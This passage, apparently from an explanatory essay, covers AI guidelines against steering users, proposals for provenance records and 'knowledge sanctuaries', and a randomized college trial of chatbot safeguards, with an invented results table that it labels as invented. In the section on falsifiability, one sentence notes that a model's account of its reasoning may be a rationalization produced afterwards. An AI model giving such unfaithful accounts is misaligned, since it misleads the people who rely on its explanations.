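OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behaviour. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to flatter users or steer them towards the models' own agenda, and to describe the significant views on contested questions fairly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has similar rules and also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason it gives, which is close to step 4, is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect a whole society.

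That addition matters because a model could obey every rule against steering and still do all of a user's thinking. Anthropic's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on the model. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve needs a different kind of help. The test resembles asking whether a person chose what to delegate, but the model often has to guess the answer. Mira, who believed a chatbot's remark about laetrile, never told it whether she wanted to form her own view.

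OpenAI leaves more of this to the businesses and schools that build on its models. In one Model Spec example, a developer has told a maths tutor to give hints, and the model should keep giving hints even when the student demands the solution.

A company's guidelines show how it wants its models to behave, but not whether they do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests testing whether a model spots false assumptions in a request and challenges them respectfully, though it acknowledges that users may find unrequested alternatives pedantic. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to keep such challenges rare, but a school buying a tool for its pupils can insist on more of them.

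### Keeping knowledge that people can check

If variety has already fallen, recovery depends on people still producing and preserving knowledge outside the usual AI answers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends supporting librarians, journalists, academics and editors. It also proposes that libraries, universities and cultural organizations maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections vetted by people. In the town, this might mean paying an archivist to preserve the abandoned tram line plan and someone else to count cars and publish the figures.

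A sanctuary could narrow knowledge as well as protect it, because curators who keep only "foundational" material might discard the tram plan. Paying people to make new observations therefore seems more useful than building better sanctuaries. Running several different models or making AI deliberately imprecise wouldn't produce new observations, such as car counts.

The paper's technical proposals begin with provenance, a secure record of who made a piece of content, with what tool and on whose authority. A record that followed the resident's estimate of 800 cars a day through the model's training would have shown her that the chatbot's figure came partly from her. Current tools for labelling AI-generated content can't trace a figure this way, and a label doesn't show whether the content is true. Provenance records could also expose people who have good reasons to write anonymously, a risk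 the paper acknowledges.

It also says AI agents should earn trust through competence, falsifiability and virtues such as honesty about their limits. Competence would include distinguishing established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and updating related beliefs when a fact changes. Before an agent worked unsupervised in medicine or law, the public would help set the maximum level of error allowed.

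A falsifiable answer would include its evidence and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. A chatbot might say that closing the street should help the shops unless the nearby car park closes too, and the council could then check that condition. But a model's account of its reasoning may be a rationalization it produced afterwards. The paper offers these ideas as a framework and does not report testing them.

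### An evaluation a school or employer could run

No organization can test all of this, but a college could check whether a particular safeguard works for its own students. Contractor and Reyes (2026) provide much of the method in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They randomly chose which of 211 undergraduates could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay, then tested everyone without AI immediately afterward and a week later. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, and their essays were no more alike than those of students without access. So a college shouldn't assume that the group without AI will do best.

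Suppose the college wants to test a chatbot that asks students what they think and why before it answers. The college could run the test as follows.

1. **Assign students at random** to the new chatbot, an ordinary one or no chatbot, for six weeks of coursework. If classmates are likely to share answers, assign whole classes, and use enough classes to make the comparison fair.
2. **Plant wrong answers** among the chatbots' replies, making them equally hard to spot for both groups. Tell students beforehand that some replies will be wrong, and correct every error afterwards.
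3. **Give a supervised test without AI** at least four weeks after the chatbots are gone. It should include new problems, to measure skill, and some finished answers to judge, to measure whether students can still evaluate other people's work.
4. **Set an open question without AI**, such as whether the town should close its high street. People who don't know which group a student was in should sort the answers by position and by reason, then calculate D for each. The groups must be the same size for a fair comparison.

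The college should include everyone in the results, even students who abandoned their chatbot. Eastwood and colleagues left out students who never used theirs, which is reasonable for studying how people experience a tool. But if a safeguard drives away impatient students and the college counts only those who stay, the safeguard will look better than it is. The college should also record time spent, use of other chatbots and how often students give up on the final test. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which involved 1,222 people, those who lost access to AI gave up more often than those who never had it.

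If students accept 80% of an ordinary chatbot's wrong answers and each student sees one planted error, the college would need about 140 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 65%. Planting several errors per student would reduce that number, though four answers from one student provide less information than one answer from each of four students. An employer could use the same design with routine reports instead of coursework, as long as nobody acted on the planted errors.

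Now suppose the college tests three safeguards in this way and gets the following results, which are invented.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Warning on every answer | Asks for reasons first | Offers several viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 93% | 70% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 57% | 60% | 79% |
| Score on later unaided test | 60% | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| Effective number of positions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

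After the warning, students accept 23 percentage points fewer of both the right and the wrong answers, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. If the college counts only wrong answers, it will miss this and the warning will look like a success. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, students would reject about 22 more right answers and about one more wrong answer in every 100 answers it gave.

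The chatbot that asks for reasons makes students better at spotting errors and working alone, but as a group they end up with fewer different positions, perhaps because it asks everybody the same questions. The chatbot that offers several viewpoints makes students disagree more but doesn't make them better at checking answers, so some of them may have copied different answers.

The college should decide before the trial which measure matters most, or it will be tempted to report whichever one improved. For a nursing course, the most important measure would probably be how many wrong answers students accept, and for a politics course it might be the range of positions they can defend without help.
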